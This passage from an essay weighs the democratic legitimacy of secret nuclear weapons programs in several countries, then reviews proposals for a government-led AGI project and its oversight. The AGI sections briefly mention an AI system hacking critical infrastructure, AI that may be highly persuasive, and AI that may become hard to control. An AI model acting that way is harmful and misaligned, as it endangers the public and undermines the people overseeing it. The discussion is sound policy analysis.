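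Five days later Hughes asked Churchill for more parliamentary control, and Churchill again declined. Sir Herbert Williams, a Conservative, objected that any member could have found exactly £100 million in that year's estimates for the Ministry of Supply (Hansard, 1952). But that was Churchill's first full year in office, so Williams's point does not show that Attlee's governments were open about the spending. In 1956 another Conservative minister refused to give Hughes the figures for 1951 to 1955 (Hansard, 1956).

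Roitto's *Dissenting Visions* (2015) counts 150 references to atomic energy in the British Parliament in 1945 and 1946, and argues that members' questions limited the government's room for secret dealings with Washington. On atomic diplomacy, this is a useful correction to Margaret Gowing, the official historian, who held that Parliament had neither a say nor much interest in atomic matters. It is weaker evidence that Parliament controlled the weapon, because the government made the formal decision just after the period Roitto studied and members did not hear of it for over a year.

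Churchill's government decided on the hydrogen bomb somewhat more openly. A committee approved it in June 1954, but some ministers complained in Cabinet on 7 July that nobody had consulted them. The Cabinet then discussed the weapon's cost and morality and agreed to it on 26 July. The public found out the following February, when the government published its annual defence paper.

British governments kept their nuclear plans secret long after the war. Michael Quinlan, once the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *Introduction*, an essay on the Cabinet's nuclear papers, that they restricted access to papers mainly to keep information from the Soviet Union, but that Labour leaders also wanted to avoid exposing their plans to Cabinet colleagues who opposed nuclear weapons. His main example is Chevaline, a costly improvement to Britain's Polaris missiles, which Parliament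 learned about only in 1980. Members of Parliament are still asking for a way to examine nuclear spending, which one committee chair calls "ever-increasing while opaque" in the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*.

### France, Israel and South Africa

France moved towards a bomb under a series of short-lived governments, and it is hard to say which of them decided to build it. In 1952 the National Assembly funded reactors to make plutonium and rejected a Communist amendment to forbid military use. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France discussed a bomb with ministers and officials in December 1954, but those present later disagreed about whether he had approved one. Officials in the atomic energy commission and the army kept the work going as governments fell. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard, one of the last prime ministers of the Fourth Republic, ordered preparations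 for a test. Charles de Gaulle confirmed the order when he took power that summer, and France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. Deputies and newspapers had publicly discussed a French bomb for years by then, but the Assembly had never voted on whether to build one.

In Israel, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion started the program in the late 1950s with a few associates, including Shimon Peres, and France helped build a reactor at Dimona. Private donors abroad provided part of the money, which kept that part out of the state budget. After American newspapers reported on the site in December 1960, Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. Israeli governments have since neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs and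 details in 1986, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israelis can infer a great deal, but their representatives cannot openly question a minister about an arsenal the government does not acknowledge.

South Africa hid both the building of its bombs and their destruction. Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, and his successor, P. W. Botha, turned it into a weapons program known to only a few ministers. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled soon after he took office in 1989, and told Parliament on 24 March 1993, when the work was done. Telling Parliament earlier would still have given most South Africans no say, since the black majority could not vote for it until 1994. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation, Swiss companies supplied parts for enriching the uranium used in the country's six bombs, and the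 Swiss government did not know about most of the questionable deals with South Africa.

### Sweden and Switzerland argue in public

Swedish defence researchers began studying atomic weapons in 1945. Sweden's supreme commander publicly called for them in 1954, and the governing Social Democrats split. Their women's federation opposed a Swedish bomb, while Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards one. In 1958 the government postponed the decision and expanded research into protection against nuclear attack. In polls, supporters of a bomb narrowly outnumbered opponents in 1957, but a clear majority opposed it in the 1960s. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

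In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that, despite this debate, Swedish researchers had gone much further towards a weapon than the public knew. Research on protecting people from a bomb overlaps with research on designing one, and Swedes have since disagreed about whether the work exceeded what parliament had allowed.

Switzerland also began quietly. The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) quotes a confidential order of February 1946, in which the minister Karl Kobelt told a new study commission to work towards a Swiss bomb. In 1957 the head of the general staff set up another commission and forbade its members to discuss the matter with outsiders without his approval, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The secrecy ended in July 1958, when the Federal Council, the national government, issued a statement that many people read as a decision to acquire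 atomic weapons. The Council explained in August that it had decided only to keep studying the question.

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. Opponents of the bomb, who had already begun to organise, used this right to propose a ban on making, importing, storing or using atomic weapons in Switzerland. They called atomic defence collective suicide for a small country and thought a bomb would make it a target (Bolliger 2010, *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*). The Federal Council answered that the bomb would deter attack, and that using it need not endanger the Swiss much more than conventional war would. On 1 April 1962 voters rejected the ban, with 34.8 percent in favour. Four mainly French- or Italian-speaking cantons supported it, but every German-speaking canton voted against.

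The Social Democrats had a milder proposal, to require a popular vote before the army could acquire atomic weapons. They argued that it made no sense for citizens to decide minor questions but not this one. Opponents replied that voters could not act fast enough in military matters, and that informing them fully would give away secrets. American officials had given much the same reasons for keeping Congress out, but the Swiss government's supporters had to make their case to the people they wanted to exclude. The proposal failed on 26 May 1963, with 37.8 percent in favour on a turnout of under half, and the decision stayed with parliament (Bolliger 2010, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*).

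The Swiss votes were a remarkable but limited exercise in consent. Only men could vote in national elections until 1971. Voters also lacked access to the army's classified studies, which became public much later. The Independent reported that these studies showed commanders were prepared to use the bomb on Swiss soil. This information mattered to voters because the government was playing down the danger to civilians.

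### Does open debate lead to restraint?

| Country | Who authorised it? | Did the legislature know? | When did the public learn? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Attlee and five ministers, 1947 | From May 1948, but not the cost | May 1948 | First test in 1952 |
| France | Several governments; Gaillard ordered a test in 1958 | It knew of the possibility and funded the reactors | Gradually during the 1950s | First test in 1960 |
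| Israel | Ben-Gurion and a few associates | It heard in 1960 of a peaceful reactor | Through press reports, especially in 1986 | Undeclared arsenal |
| South Africa | Vorster, then Botha, with a few ministers | No | March 1993 | Six bombs, since dismantled |
| Sweden | Nobody authorised production | Yes, though perhaps not all the research | From 1954 | No bomb |
| Switzerland | Nobody authorised production | From 1958 | From 1958 | No bomb |

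These cases show fairly clearly that secrecy does not require a world war, since four governments kept the crucial choices within a small circle without one. They still had enemies, and three of them also had reasons to hide their plans from friendly governments that might have objected. The cases are not fully independent, however, because British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project and France helped Israel. Some of the secrecy may therefore have spread with the technology.

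Public debate does not always stop a bomb program. Swiss voters twice refused to restrict their government on nuclear weapons, and a government study in 1963 found that the country could build a small arsenal. Later decisions ended the program. In 1964 parliament cut an order for Mirage fighters, which the army had considered as carriers for atomic bombs, after their cost ran far over budget, and in 1969 Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can also give up the bomb without public debate, as South Africa did with its finished weapons.

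Open debate may also be a result of a government's hesitation rather than its cause. Swedish and Swiss leaders could argue at length partly because they had not committed themselves to production, while Attlee's committee had approved a plutonium reactor within five months of his taking office.

Several other differences could explain the outcomes:

- **Alliances and threats.** Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, but NATO's forces made a Soviet attack on either less likely. Britain decided before NATO existed, and Israel had no formal guarantee from a great power.
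- **Cost.** Small countries had to give up more conventional weapons to pay for a bomb. Cost alone did not decide the matter, though. Quinlan notes that France usually spent several times as much as Britain on its nuclear forces, with less evident anguish.
- **Timing.** Britain and France tested before there was a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. By the time Sweden and Switzerland had to choose, they could renounce the bomb along with many other countries.

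Sweden offers the best evidence that debate mattered. The split in Erlander's party made an early decision politically risky for him, and the years of delay allowed time for opinion to change and for the treaty to be concluded. But the cost of a bomb and the protection Sweden expected from the West also weighed against building one, so nobody can say how much the debate contributed.

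## Can a weapons program kept secret from voters be legitimate?

Britain, France and Israel could not plead a world war when they hid their bombs from voters. The United States could, and its defenders have a better argument than critics usually allow. It has four premises:

1. Congress declared war on Japan and Germany in December 1941 and voted very large sums to fight them.
2. Elected leaders may delegate the choice of weapons to officials, as they do in every war.
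3. Telling voters about the bomb would have told the enemy too, and so defeated the purpose of building it.
4. Once voters learned about the bomb, they approved.

On this view, the program was legitimate even though hardly any voters knew of it before Hiroshima. The declaration of war and the delegation gave officials their authority, the need to surprise the enemy excused their silence, and the public's later approval made up for any legitimacy the program still lacked.

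The program involved at least four decisions: to start work, to spend the money, to use the bomb and to keep it after the war. In the argument these count as one decision, but the premises fit some of them much better than others.

| Decision | War and money voted? | Delegated? | Did it need secrecy? | Approved later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To start, 1941–42 | Mostly. Roosevelt ordered the first study before Pearl Harbor and approved the plants after it | Yes, by an elected President | Yes, while Germany might be ahead | Most Americans called the bomb's development a good thing |
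| To spend, 1942–45 | Congress voted the money without knowing its purpose | Doubtful, since seven members acted for the rest | Yes against open debate, hardly against a closed committee | The main polls did not ask about cost |
| To use, 1945 | Yes, against Japan | Yes in law, though Truman mostly let existing plans proceed | Yes for the date and target, doubtful for the bomb's existence | Yes, by a large majority |
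| To keep, from 1945 | No, since the fighting was over | Yes, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Yes for designs, hardly for policy | It depended on the question |

### What had Congress authorised?

After Pearl Harbor, the House voted for war with Japan by 388 to 1 and the Senate by 82 to 0. It is hard to believe that news of atomic research would have changed the result, though Pozen, discussing secret wartime radiation experiments, suggests that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war if they had known what weapons could follow. Roosevelt's first order to Bush came two months before the votes, in peacetime, but a government needs no declaration of war to find out whether a weapon is possible. The decision to start the program therefore had about as much authority as wartime decisions usually have.

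The funding is harder to defend. In 1942 and 1943 Congress knowingly gave the War Department broad accounts, because nobody could say in advance what the war would require. Officials who drew on them for a risky new weapon were using discretion Congress had meant to give them. But when the 1944 bill came to a vote, officials knew exactly what they wanted to buy, and they and the congressional leaders hid it from the members who were voting.

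The literary scholar Elaine Scarry thinks that nuclear weapons take the decision for war away from Congress. According to *Bomb Control* in Issues in Science and Technology, she argues in her 2014 book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that they violate the idea of a social contract and the text of the Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war so that no single person can take the country into one, but a president with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people before Congress has time to meet. Scarry also compares nuclear war with torture. In a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014), she says that torture involves "zero consent on the part of the injured", while conventional war allows consent at many levels. Legislators vote for a conventional war and soldiers turn up to fight it, and enough refusals by either group would stop it.

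This argument has some force even for 1945. Hundreds of bombers burned Tokyo in March, but a single aircraft dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, and most of the people who built that bomb did not know what they were making. Yet the constitutional clause limits who may begin a war, whatever the weapon, and Congress had already declared war on Japan. The comparison with torture also overstates the role of consent in conventional war. Conscripts consent only in a limited sense, and the people who burned in Tokyo did not consent at all.

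Scarry's argument is therefore weak against the decision to bomb Japan but much stronger against keeping the weapon afterwards. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), President Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons during crises over the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and Berlin in 1959. He also authorised certain commanders to launch a strike if nobody could reach him. Congress had not declared war in either crisis.

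### Delegation, or rule by guardians?

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that decisions about the bomb had been delegated to officials in the ordinary way that all governments delegate. In 1953 he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016). He developed the point in a 1985 book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, and in a lecture drawn from it.

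Dahl's lecture *Las armas nucleares* (1985) examines guardianship, the idea, dating back to Plato, that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Nuclear weapons seem to be the best case for it, because few subjects are as technical and none could affect more people. Dahl answers that the hardest choices about these weapons are moral: whether to risk a nuclear war, what to aim at, and when it would be right to give in. Training in physics or strategy does not make anyone better at making these choices, and he thinks it may dull a person's sensitivity to the moral questions involved.

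Dahl also doubts that the technical judgments are purely technical. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics relying on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. Expertise cannot settle a choice when outcomes are uncertain and values conflict. Dahl imagines one strategy that has a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely but would kill nearly every American if it failed, and another that is much less likely to prevent war but would kill about a quarter of the population if war came. Similarly, the scientists on the Target Committee of 1945 could calculate blast damage but had no special insight into whether the target should be a city.

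Dahl still offers some support to defenders of the Manhattan Project. He says that people can take back authority they have delegated, whereas people under guardians have given it up for good and can recover it only by revolution. He grants that American nuclear officials are formally, and to some extent really, under political control. But he also writes of a control that "we have never had", in a passage from the book quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*.

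Voters can take back authority only if they know that someone is using it. When they gave Roosevelt a fourth term in November 1944, government plants were already making material for bombs. Voters had the legal power to remove him, but they could not count the bomb for or against him because they did not know about it. Finding out late about the decisions to start the program and fund it did limited damage, because a later Congress could close the plants and voters could punish anyone who had wasted the money; but no election could reverse the decision to use the bomb.

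But if physicists have no special moral competence, neither do voters, which is awkward for Dahl's argument. He cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two ways of fighting an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. Many switched their choice when the same options were described in different words, and sophisticated respondents did so as often as naive ones. Dahl's better argument is that freedom entitles people to share in making the laws they live under, even if they sometimes decide badly. That is a good reason for Americans to have had a say in starting an arms race that would endanger them, but a weaker reason for letting them decide the fate of Hiroshima, since other people would suffer from a mistake.

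### Can overseers or leakers fill the gap?

If voters cannot watch the officials they have trusted, someone else might do it for them. The political theorist Rahul Sagar finds problems with every possible overseer he examines in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Judges lack the expertise to second-guess national security claims, so they tend to defer. Legislators on oversight committees depend on the executive for much of their information. They also work in secret, so the public cannot tell whether they do the job well.

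Leaks avoid that problem but create others. A leaker is unelected, chooses which facts to release, and often stays anonymous, so readers cannot judge the motive. Sagar would excuse an unauthorised disclosure only if the leaker has clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, releases no more than necessary, avoids disproportionate harm to public safety, and is willing to identify themselves.

The Manhattan Project supports much of this. The seven congressional leaders who knew about the bomb asked for no independent advice, and the people who leaked the most were Soviet spies. Sagar's conditions also have a troubling result. A Chicago scientist who took the Franck Report to a newspaper in the summer of 1945 would probably have failed them, because the planned attack was not clearly unlawful and exposing it might have cost American lives. That would have left voters with no legitimate way to learn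 about the decision that most needed their attention.

Sagar may, however, be too pessimistic about oversight. A check can be worth having even if the public cannot verify how well it works. Albert Engel's threats eventually got him into Oak Ridge. The members of the joint committee that Congress created in 1946 knew far more than he ever did, though by 1949 they were hardly independent of the weapons program. If oversight and leaks both work badly, a government can also keep fewer secrets.

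### Could voters have approved the secrecy in advance?

Voters may want their government to keep certain secrets, but nobody can ask them about a particular secret without giving it away. According to Pozen, the political theorist Dennis Thompson compared this difficulty to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Thompson proposed getting around it by having citizens and their representatives debate the rules for secrecy in public while the things those rules cover stay hidden. For example, voters can approve the use of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars they are.

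Congress could have done something similar in 1942 by passing an open law that let the President develop new weapons in secret, capped the spending, named a closed committee to follow the work and required a full account when the fighting ended. Germany would have learned very little from such a law, since every government at war develops weapons. So the need to surprise the enemy justifies less secrecy than defenders suppose, because it required hiding the bomb but not the arrangements for keeping it secret.

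Immanuel Kant's test of publicity gives a similar result. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies only to the maxim, which may leave room for actual secrecy. A government can openly say that it hides weapons research from its enemies, but it can hardly say that it hides the research from Congress because members might think it a poor gamble, which seems to have been one of Bush's reasons.

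*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's defence by asking what political authority is. Philosophers often describe authority as content-independent: people should follow a legitimate order because of who gave it, whatever they think of its merits. On this view, a taxpayer might have a duty to fund a program without knowing what it is. But that duty depends on whether officials acted within their powers, which outsiders cannot check if they have never heard of the program.

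A weakness of Thompson's solution is that a rule can be so broad that approving it settles very little. Someone who agreed in 1942 to secret work on new weapons would probably have pictured better tanks and aircraft. Pozen argues more generally that a public rule gives people real notice only of the secrets they could have expected it to cover.

Pozen doubts that a people can consent to deep secrets. People can agree on a rule for ordinary secrets, accept some ignorance for a while and judge the results later. But when outsiders can neither learn of a policy nor influence it, he says, letting officials proceed is less a delegation than "an abdication of collective agency". Officials may believe the public would agree with them, but they have little basis for this, because testing it would mean telling more people.

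The Manhattan Project is not an easy case for Pozen either. Its officials guessed public opinion correctly, as pollsters found that August. A surveillance program might remain secret for decades, but a bomb cannot stay hidden once someone has dropped it, so voters were always going to find out and judge for themselves. These are fair replies about starting and funding the program, but they do not help much with the attack on Hiroshima, because voters learned of the bomb from the attack they might have wanted to prevent.

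By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered and Japan was in no position to build an atomic bomb. Surprise and the safety of prisoners were still good reasons to hide the date and target city of the attack, but they were weaker reasons to hide the bomb's existence. Americans needed to know only that the bomb existed to start debating it.

The decision to keep the weapon came closest to Thompson's model. Congress debated in public what officials should be allowed to hide, then wrote the rule into law. But the rule was so broad that the government could keep even the number of bombs secret, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the country had too many.

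### Did an emergency make consent unnecessary?

A defender might accept that voters never consented but say that the danger was too great for their consent to matter. The philosopher Michael Walzer set out the best-known version of this idea in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that leaders may break even the rule against attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", when defeat is close and would be a catastrophe for their whole community. Walzer thought Britain could justify bombing German cities this way while it stood almost alone against Hitler, but not later in the war, when it had powerful allies and other ways to fight.

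Walzer argued that a grave enough emergency can excuse bombing a city. He was not writing about secrecy, but hiding a research program from voters is a much smaller wrong, so such an emergency should excuse that too. If anything could justify acting without voters' consent, it was American officials' reasonable fear in 1942 that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first.

The excuse applies poorly to the later decisions. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence knew that Germany was far from a bomb, and Walzer did not regard Japan as the same kind of threat. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) quotes his view that Japan's leaders were "engaged in a more ordinary sort of military expansion". Walzer concluded that the United States needed only to defeat them, not to overthrow their government, and that it should have reconsidered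 its demand for unconditional surrender.

Many people in Asia would dispute the word "ordinary". Millions of civilians died under Japanese occupation, and more were dying every week in the summer of 1945. A longer war, or a settlement that left the same commanders in power, would have had victims too. Walzer can answer that this danger did not justify deliberately killing other civilians, but his description of the Japanese threat makes the choice look easier than it was.

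Secrecy also leaves insiders to judge whether an emergency exists. In 1944, only insiders knew that the danger of a German atomic bomb had faded. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but there is no sign that the officials in charge formally reviewed whether to continue the program. Outsiders could not ask for a review because they did not know the program existed.

### What did the public approve in 1945?

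Defenders are right that Americans approved of the bombing. Gallup polled them from 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, to 15 August, the day after Japan surrendered. Gallup (2005) gives the wording and results, and the Pew Research Center notes that the interviews were face to face. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) collects other pollsters' questions from that autumn, with the dates they released their results.

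| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 10–15 August | "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" | Approve 85%, disapprove 10% |
| Gallup, 24–29 August | Was the development of the atomic bomb a good thing or a bad thing? | Good 69%, bad 17% |
| Gallup, released 27 October (Jackson) | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making bombs, or should the United States keep it? | Security Council 17%, United States 71% |
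| National Opinion Research Center, released 24 November (Jackson) | Should the country rely more on making better bombs than anyone else, or on a world organisation to stop every country using them? | Better bombs 43%, world organisation 48% |
| Roper for *Fortune*, released 30 November (Jackson) | Which of four statements comes closest to your view of how we used the bomb? | No bombs at all 4.5%; one on an unpopulated region first 13.8%; two on cities, as happened 53.5%; many more, quickly, before Japan could surrender 22.7% |

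Wording alone does not explain the 85 percent in Gallup's first poll. Gallup's question offered no alternative to the attack and reached people in the week the war ended. But Elmo Roper's poll for *Fortune* did offer alternatives, and about three quarters of respondents still chose the bombing of cities or something harsher.

Under the law of agency, a person who approves an agent's unauthorized act is normally bound by that approval only if he knew the important facts. It is reasonable to apply the same test to poll respondents who approve of a secret weapons program after the fact. In 1945 the public had not seen the Franck Report or Szilard's petition. It did not know that most of the scientists polled in Chicago had preferred a demonstration to an immediate full-scale attack, or that Truman's advisers had disagreed about letting Japan keep its Emperor.

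Respondents also had to guess what the bomb had achieved. In the same *Fortune* survey, more than half thought Japan would have held out for at least another six months without it. The government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in July 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the bomb. Historians have since challenged that conclusion, but an informed judgment would have depended on evidence of this kind.

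Roper's question described a demonstration in one sentence and left out the scientists' argument that a surprise attack could ruin the chances of controlling the bomb. Americans might have answered differently if they had known more, but they would not necessarily have opposed the attack. Sagan and Sinclair repeated Roper's question with 2,000 Americans in June 2024, and 36.7 percent said that the United States should not have used atomic bombs at all. When those respondents were reminded that Japan had refused to surrender unconditionally, fewer than half chose to end the war and let Japan keep its government. Of those who had first preferred a demonstration, 82 percent accepted atomic or conventional attacks on cities if it failed.

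These are the views of people with no relatives fighting in the Pacific, and Sagan and Sinclair's options do not include an invasion. Their results show that answers can shift in either direction when people have to face the consequences of a choice. So nobody can say how a fully informed public would have voted in 1945, and defenders cannot treat the vote of an uninformed public as settling the matter.

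Approval in a poll is an odd basis for legitimacy because it changes. In 2005, Gallup found 57 percent in favour of the bombing. In a recent Pew survey reported by Mahoning Matters, 35 percent called it justified, 31 percent said it was not and 33 percent were unsure. If the majority of 1945 made the decision legitimate, a later majority against it would presumably make it illegitimate. Whether people could have refused matters more. Americans were asked about Hiroshima after the city had been destroyed, when they could only express regret.

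The public could still refuse to pay for more bombs, so its later approval of the decision to keep them had some meaning. Americans also had several years of elections to raise the subject. But their preferences were less settled than the 71 percent support for keeping the secret suggests. When pollsters asked what should protect the country, slightly more chose a world organisation than an American lead in bombs.

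Kennette Benedict, a former director of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that citizens' participation in national security policy has not been treated as legitimate since the war. If she is right, the approval given in 1945 also replaced later consent.

### Does a vote at home give authority over people abroad?

A democratic procedure can give officials authority over the people who take part in it. It could entitle Truman to act for Americans, tax them and send them to fight, but it could not give him authority over the residents of Hiroshima, who included many Koreans under Japanese rule, or over the Bikini islanders whom the Navy moved in 1946 to make way for tests. Whether he could rightly kill civilians in Japan depended on the law and morality of war, and a unanimous vote in Congress would not have changed the answer. Pozen's view that governments owe foreigners less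 information is compatible with this, because a person with no right to learn a military secret can still have a right not to become its victim. Keeping the weapon raises a similar problem in peacetime. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* cites French testing in Polynesia, where secrecy helped to expose thousands of civilians to radiation. Cheneval (2024) concludes in *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority* that the storage, research and testing of nuclear weapons should belong to an authority above the state, though he accepts that this would bring new risks. Without such an authority, a national procedure can at best make a government answerable to its own citizens for what it does to others.

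### What would each side accept?

A defender of wartime secrecy can accept quite strict conditions on it without giving up the argument. The legislature must have recognised the danger, and an elected leader with a real chance to refuse must approve each stage. Officials must be hiding the program from an enemy, not from critics at home, and they must give a full account once the enemy can no longer use it. Roosevelt's approval of the plants in 1942 meets most of these conditions. The refusal in 1945 to tell Engel what he was being asked to fund is much harder to reconcile with them.

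Critics who follow Thompson and Pozen would grant that a secret program was legitimate if the government did more to replace the voters it left out:

- Congress sets the rules in public beforehand, and they are specific enough about the kinds of weapon, the money and the time allowed for people to foresee what they might cover.
- Some legislators from outside the program, including members of the opposition, know its purpose, have their own experts and can stop the money.
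- The program needs fresh approval when the threat that justified it disappears.
- A separate decision precedes any use of the weapon, and the people who make it hear the alternatives and the dissent.
- The government publishes those alternatives and objections while voters can still hold the same officials to account.

Defenders could probably agree to most of this for research and spending, but they would resist having to reveal the weapon before its first use because they think surprise may save lives. Many critics would insist on revealing it first unless the danger was immediate, since voters have no other chance to influence the decision to use it.

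Some objections would remain even if a government met every condition. Walzer would not let any procedure authorise an attack on civilians outside a supreme emergency. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* finds that no approach to nuclear strategy is sufficiently compatible with democracy, although governments could avoid some of the problems, including secrecy and excessive executive power. Scarry would accept only abolishing the weapons, because she thinks no legislature can rightfully give one person the power to use them.

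## Who wants a government-led AGI project, and how secret would it be?

Unlike the Manhattan Project, the main proposals for a government-led AGI project do not depend on keeping the project's existence secret. Most would give Congress a role in funding or supervising it. They would restrict access to the research, and at least one would hide much more. The US government has not started such a project, but during 2026 it took more control over private AI companies, partly through reviews and requests that it kept from the public.

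### A forecast and a recommendation from 2024

The idea reached a wide audience through Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024 as part of a longer series. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a description of what would happen, though he also called it the only sane option. He expected roughly this sequence:

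1. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, convinces officials that AI is a military technology.
2. The leading companies agree to merge their efforts, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government.
3. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.
4. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, where they accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

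Aschenbrenner expected the companies to become something like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which build weapons under government contract, rather than be taken over outright. But he put "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he wrote that they would merge, so he evidently did not expect them to have much choice. Once the danger had passed, he thought, they could sell civilian products based on the work.

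He wanted Congress to fund the project and act as a check on it. In a footnote he wrote that Congress and "even the Vice President" had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. He overstated the secrecy a little, since Vice President Wallace and seven congressional leaders did know. Senate confirmation would still be an improvement, because Groves took command without having to answer questions at a public hearing. But it would not give senators a say over what the officials they confirmed decided to build.

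This forecast's deadline has not yet passed. At the end of 2026 the leading companies were still separate and competing, but intelligence officials had become much more involved in their work, as Aschenbrenner expected.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a government body that reports to Congress on what trade with China means for national security. In November 2024, its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) formally recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations.

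Congress would therefore have authorised the program openly, and AI, cloud and data centre companies would have worked on it under contract. The commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give the work a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before others. The commission did not propose a secret site or a hidden budget, so it seems to have had the Manhattan Project's scale and urgency in mind rather than its secrecy. It did not say who would supervise the program. Congress has not created the program, but if it had, long contracts would have given it fewer occasions to reconsider.

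### A project too large to hide

Harris and Harris (2025) worked out a much more detailed plan in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The two brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. They were writing about superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks.

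Harris and Harris thought the Department of Energy would probably have to lead, with support from the Pentagon's research agency, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving work from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore proposed a partnership in which companies would develop the AI and the department would supervise from a distance, while closely monitoring security, the controllability of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command.

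Cost was another reason to keep private investors involved. The largest data centre companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris suggested that private investors keep funding more capable models and receive profits from those the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and control research, which investors have little reason to fund.

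Congress would have to approve any large sum. But Harris and Harris wanted "no-year" money, which an agency can keep unspent past the end of the fiscal year, and they acknowledged that Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. Such funding is much more defensible than the discretionary fund Bush wanted in 1942, because Congress would know what it was buying, but legislators would have fewer regular chances to refuse funding.

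Harris and Harris reported that all their sources agreed the United States could not conceal the project from China, because its data centre would use too much energy. Splitting the computers among several sites would not solve the problem, according to intelligence specialists, because the links between them would be too vulnerable. In Pozen's terms, the project could be at most a shallow secret. Officials could hardly justify hiding its existence from American voters if China would know about it from the start.

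Even if the public knew about a government-led AGI project, the government could still hide what it did. Harris and Harris wanted to combine the project from the first day with operations to delay and disrupt Chinese AI programs, and they accepted that this might provoke retaliation. The published version of their plan blacks out passages about these operations and randomises the length of each gap so that readers cannot tell how much is missing. Voters might therefore know that the project existed, and perhaps approve of it, while operations that could draw them into a conflict remained a deep secret.

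Harris and Harris gave more thought to oversight than the commission had. They wanted checks in place before anyone needed them, since a small group that already controlled a superintelligence might be able to evade new ones. Their suggestions and open questions included:

- how many people should have to approve a major decision independently, and which decisions count as major;
- direct and constant contact between overseers and technical staff, because some companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears;
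- legal protection for whistleblowers, together with a duty to report problems;
- a rule that nobody may question an AI system alone if tests show it to be highly persuasive;
- the power to halt development after a serious security breach, or if controlling the AI looks too difficult or oversight is failing.

They borrowed some of this from the nuclear chain of command, in which officers on the spot make a few decisions and their superiors make the others. They recognised that the comparison has limits. An officer with a nuclear weapon has roughly two choices, where to aim and whether to launch, whereas a person with a superintelligent AI could ask it for almost anything. Someone would therefore have to check the instructions as well as the person giving them.

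Harris and Harris said the project must ultimately answer to elected representatives, but listed how to achieve this as a question for its designers to settle. They also recommended that the United States publicly commit to being as transparent as it could, partly to attract allies. But they expected that, for security, the group in control would have to stay small and share little about its major decisions. They acknowledged this conflict but did not resolve it.

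### Checks inside a project under direct control

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined a scenario in which the government has a larger role, centralising AGI development in one project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether this was likely or desirable, and used interviews with experts to work out how to make it less dangerous.

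Hastings-Woodhouse's most important proposal for the project's legitimacy is a board of technical experts with the legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or refuse key decisions, above all whether to train a new model or give an existing one more freedom to act. Unlike the Interim Committee of 1945, which could only advise, the board could stop the work. It would make a new decision at each checkpoint, and development could not continue until staff had made a positive case that going further was safe. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

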